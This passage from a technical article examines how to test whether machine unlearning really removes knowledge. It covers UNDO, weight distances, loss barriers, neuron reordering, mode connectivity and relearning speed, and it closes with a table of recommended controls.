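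They also tried starting points between the two extremes, in a method called UNDO. It takes a model with weights θ that an ordinary method has already unlearned, and damages it:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α)·θ + α·β·N.

UNDO damages an unlearned model by mixing its weights with N, a set of random weights like those of a new network. α sets the amount of damage and β the strength of the noise, so α = 0 changes nothing and α = β = 1 leaves only a new network. The damaged model then learns to copy the outputs of the unlearned one. Lee, Foote and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more computation makes the model more resistant to relearning. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it used 60% to 80% of the computation.

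Like Weight Distortion, UNDO amounts to partial retraining. That probably explains its resistance better than distance does, since noise without a repair moved the Qwen model's weights a long way but caused almost no forgetting.

### Close to the original without its knowledge

A model's position relative to the original is compatible with both having the knowledge and lacking it:

| Position | Has the knowledge | Lacks the knowledge |
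|---|---|---|
| Close to the original, no barrier | Llama after RMU, which relearned TOFU easily | A pretrained model, compared with a copy that memorized planted numbers |
| Far from the original, with a barrier | A copy with reordered neurons, or a second training run on the same data | A network retrained from random weights without the forget set |

In Pandey's experiment, a fine-tuned Llama memorized the planted numbers. We can treat it as the original model and the pretrained model as the unlearned one. Their weights are close, and the model halfway between them has no higher loss on held-out text than either one, so steps 1 and 2 seem to hold. But step 3 is false in this case, because the pretrained model was never trained on the numbers and has a 1 in 10^16 chance of guessing a random 16-digit number.

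A defender of the argument could fairly reply that a light fine-tuning run put the numbers in, so a short move was enough to take them out. But this changes the argument, which now depends on whether the unlearning move is too short to undo the learning, and so on how far the learning moved the weights. NPO and RMU moved the weights on TOFU less than a third of the distance between the original model and the retrained reference. This is at most a mild warning, since the direction also matters and two training runs differ partly by chance. Moving further than the reference is not reassuring either, as selective pruning showed.

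A short move can also erase knowledge that came from the original training. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) analyzes a simplified case in which the forget set and the retain set use different input features. Suppose a model outputs 2x₁ + 0.1x₂, the retain examples all have x₂ = 0 and the forget examples all have x₁ = 0. Fine-tuning on the retain set never changes the weight 0.1, because x₂ is always zero there, so it never removes what the model learned from the forget set. Setting that weight to zero does remove it, and moves the model only 0.1 from its original weights.

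The paper's remedy is to set the weights for the forget-set features to zero before fine-tuning. In the example, this moves the model by only 0.1 and removes everything it learned from the forget examples. If the forget and retain sets share features, keeping the shared part protects the retain set but also keeps some of what the model should forget. Whether a small update can erase knowledge therefore depends on how widely the knowledge is spread and how much it overlaps with the rest, and the length of the update doesn't show either.

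### Far from the original with all its knowledge

Reordering a network's hidden neurons produces a copy that is distant in weight space but has forgotten nothing. For example, a network might have two hidden neurons that each multiply the input x by a weight u, replace a negative result with zero, and multiply what is left by a second weight v. The network's output is the sum of the two results, which always equals x when u = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1).

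Swapping the two neurons gives u = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1). The network still outputs x for every input x, but all four weights have changed by 2, so the copy is at a distance of 4 from the original. Halfway between the two networks, every weight and every output is zero. For inputs of 1 and −1, the squared error rises from 0 at both ends to 1 in the middle.

The neurons in a layer of 512 can be ordered in more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways, and each order gives a copy with the same behavior and knowledge. A developer who had to prove unlearning by showing a large distance or a high loss barrier between the original and new weights could pass by shuffling the neurons.

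The remedy is to align the two networks before comparing them. One method, activation matching, runs the same inputs through both. It then works through the layers in order, rearranging one network's neurons so that their activity matches the other's as closely as it can. It doesn't test every possible order, so it can miss the best one.

How well alignment works also depends on the width of the network. In ResNet-20 networks sixteen times the usual width, it removes the barrier between separately trained models. Kiss and colleagues report that large barriers remain at the usual width and at twice that width. A barrier that remains after alignment in a narrow network is therefore weak evidence that the two models contain different knowledge.

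Ordinary unlearning starts from the original weights, and nothing in the process should reorder the neurons, so there is usually no need to align the neurons of the original and unlearned models. Alignment matters when one of the two models comes from a separate training run.

The same problem arises without deliberate shuffling when a model is trained again on the same data. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. Each learned to sort elliptic curves, a family of equations from number theory, into two classes. Any two models agreed on more than 98.8% of the test curves.

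Konda then interpolated between all 1,225 pairs and found a barrier every time. The lowest accuracy along each line was between 11% and 82%, although the models at both ends scored about 99%. A model that is right 11% of the time on a question with two possible answers has mostly reversed its answers, so it must still be able to distinguish the classes.

Konda didn't align the neurons and so expected large barriers. The experiment can't show how much of each barrier would remain after alignment, but it does show what a simple check on the raw weights would find. If a company retrained its model on all its data, including the records it should delete, a high barrier could separate the new model from the original even though the new model had learned from every record.

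The barrier that Siddiqui and colleagues found between the original model and their retrained reference may likewise come from chance differences between runs rather than from leaving out the forget set.

### Three questions about a path

The claim that a path leads from an unlearned model back to its original can mean three different things:

- A low-loss path of some shape exists between them.
- The straight line between them has no barrier.
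- Someone with neither the original weights nor the forget set can find a way back to the knowledge.

A low-loss path between two models almost always exists. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) uses earlier theorems to prove that such a path joins any two sufficiently large networks that fit the same data, even if one recognizes objects by their shape and the other by their background. In the paper's version of the result, one more neuron per layer than the task requires is enough, under some conditions on the type of neuron. On the retain set, a low-loss path should also join the original model to a perfectly retrained reference, so the existence of a path is not a sign of hidden knowledge.

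Linear interpolation shows whether there is a loss barrier on the straight line between the unlearned and original models. But it requires the original weights, and anyone who has those already has the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Interpolation is certain to recover that knowledge because the line ends at the original model.

An outsider without the original weights has to find the direction that leads back to them, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to it. In a model with a billion weights, someone moving in a random direction would typically have to travel about 30,000 units to get one unit closer to the original. A successful search needs information about the right direction, which usually comes from training data.

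Retraining can restore forgotten material even when the data does not contain it. Siddiqui and colleagues restored forgotten images by training on the retain set alone, though an outsider may not have the retain set either. Earlier work on the BLUR benchmark reported that harmless data restores more when its topic is closer to the forgotten one. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), which studied recovery through harmless data, points out a flaw in comparisons of this kind. If every dataset gets the same number of passes, a larger dataset gets more training steps, so the effect of more training can be mistaken for an effect of topic.

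The paper tracked recovery step by step, concluded that topic is not the main factor, and proposed similarity in sentence structure instead. If that is right, a developer can't prevent relearning by restricting access to texts about the forgotten subject. Failed relearning attempts would also be harder to interpret, because an outsider with different data might succeed.

Rounding the weights to save memory can bring back forgotten answers without any search or training data. Step 4 of the argument therefore needs its own tests, and measuring the length of the line or the loss along it can't replace them.

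### What Lubana and colleagues claimed

Lubana and colleagues also studied what a straight line can show about how two networks make predictions. They call two networks mechanistically similar if both are unaffected by changes to the same input features. Two networks are dissimilar if, for example, changing the background harms one's predictions but not the other's.

In one experiment, researchers added a small box to some CIFAR-10 training images to control which features a network used. The box's position indicated the class, so a network could learn to use the box and ignore the picture. A low-loss curve joined networks trained with and without the box, but a barrier remained on the straight line between them even after alignment. The curve was also specific to the data used to find it, and performance along it was no longer stable on images with a random box position or a different picture.

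They then took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on images without a box. With a low or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed connected to its starting point by a barrier-free line and still relied on the box. With a high learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box.

The table shows accuracy for networks first trained with the box in 60% of the images, then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean images. In the last column, the box matches the label but the picture comes from another class, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

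| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the network's predictions still matched the box 90% of the time when the picture contradicted it, so step 3 clearly holds here. But training on the clean images did not penalize using the box, which makes this case similar to unlearning by training on the retain set alone. Methods that also train on the forget set might behave differently.

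Connectivity-based fine-tuning, which Siddiqui and colleagues later adapted for unlearning, creates a barrier between the new network and the starting one. It also trains the new network to represent images of the same class alike, with or without the box. The barrier was not enough by itself when Lubana and colleagues tested it on a related dataset, where the giveaway was a second picture attached to the first. In one setting, a barrier separated the two networks, but adding the second picture, which the new network should have ignored, still cut its accuracy from 71.3% to 20.1%.

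These experiments led to the conjecture that two trained networks use different mechanisms if no barrier-free line can join them, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order. This is equivalent to conjecturing that networks with the same mechanisms can always be joined by such a line. It doesn't imply that networks joined by such a line have the same mechanisms.

Lubana and colleagues explicitly don't rule out a barrier-free line between networks with different mechanisms, and they mention linear models as an example. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and should return x₁, but x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the first input and one with weights (0, 1) uses only the second, yet both fit the training data perfectly, and so does every point on the line between them.

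They regard such cases as exceptional and mainly theoretical. They also proved a theorem in the opposite direction to the conjecture, for a simplified network with one hidden layer. If two such networks rely on features of different complexity, no reordering of neurons makes the line between them barrier-free. A barrier-free line is therefore some evidence of similar mechanisms, but it is weak evidence for unlearning, where the models may process text in the same way and differ only in whether they retain a particular fact.

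Cheng and Amiri reverse the conjecture by citing Lubana and colleagues for the finding that a barrier-free line shows shared mechanisms. They rely on this reversed version to infer that NPO works like retraining, because a smooth line connects the NPO model to a retrained reference. Their other inference, that methods without a smooth line work differently from retraining, has the right direction. It requires both the control line between two retrained references and a check that the barrier remains after the models are aligned.

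Zhao and colleagues state the direction of the implication correctly but omit the condition about symmetries. That condition is needed because rescaling a network's weights can create an arbitrarily high barrier without changing its mechanism, as their own examples show. Lubana and colleagues set aside rescaled copies because ordinary training is unlikely to produce them.

### Controls for a sound test

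Relearning speed is more direct evidence of retained knowledge than distance or barriers, but it needs a baseline because a capable model can also learn new material quickly. Suppose an unlearned model needs 50 training steps to answer most forget-set questions. A reference model fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, without the forget set, needs 60 steps, and one trained from random weights needs 600. The unlearned model seems to have kept very little of the forget set when compared with the first reference, but nearly all of it when compared with the second.

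The right baseline depends on when the model learned the knowledge. If the model learned it during fine-tuning, as on TOFU, the right reference is the one that shares the pretrained weights, because it has the same general skills. If the model learned it during pretraining, that reference may already have the knowledge, and almost any unlearned model would look successful by comparison. The developer then needs a reference trained from random weights on filtered data, with as much training as the original had. Few developers can afford this for a large model, so the closest substitute may be to test the same method on small models, as Lee, Foote and colleagues did.

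A stricter random-direction control reuses the sizes of the actual weight changes instead of drawing new random numbers. Kiss and colleagues took the difference between two networks and reversed the sign of each weight's change with a probability of one half. Each weight in the resulting model is exactly as far from its starting value as it is in the second network, so the control also matches how the change is distributed over the layers.

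| Control | How to set it up | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Matched retrained reference | Repeat the original training without the forget set, from the same starting weights and for the same number of steps | Taking general ability, or a normal distance from the original, for retained knowledge |
| Second seed on the same data | Repeat the original training with the forget set and a new random seed | Taking chance differences between runs for removal |
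| Alignment of hidden units | Match the neuron order of separately trained models before measuring distances and barriers | Taking a different neuron order for different knowledge |
| Random direction of equal length | Apply the unlearning changes to the original weights with randomly reversed signs | Crediting a method with effects that any change of that size would have |
| Relearning speed | Fine-tune the unlearned model and one that never had the data on the same examples, at several learning rates | Taking quick learning of new material for recovery |
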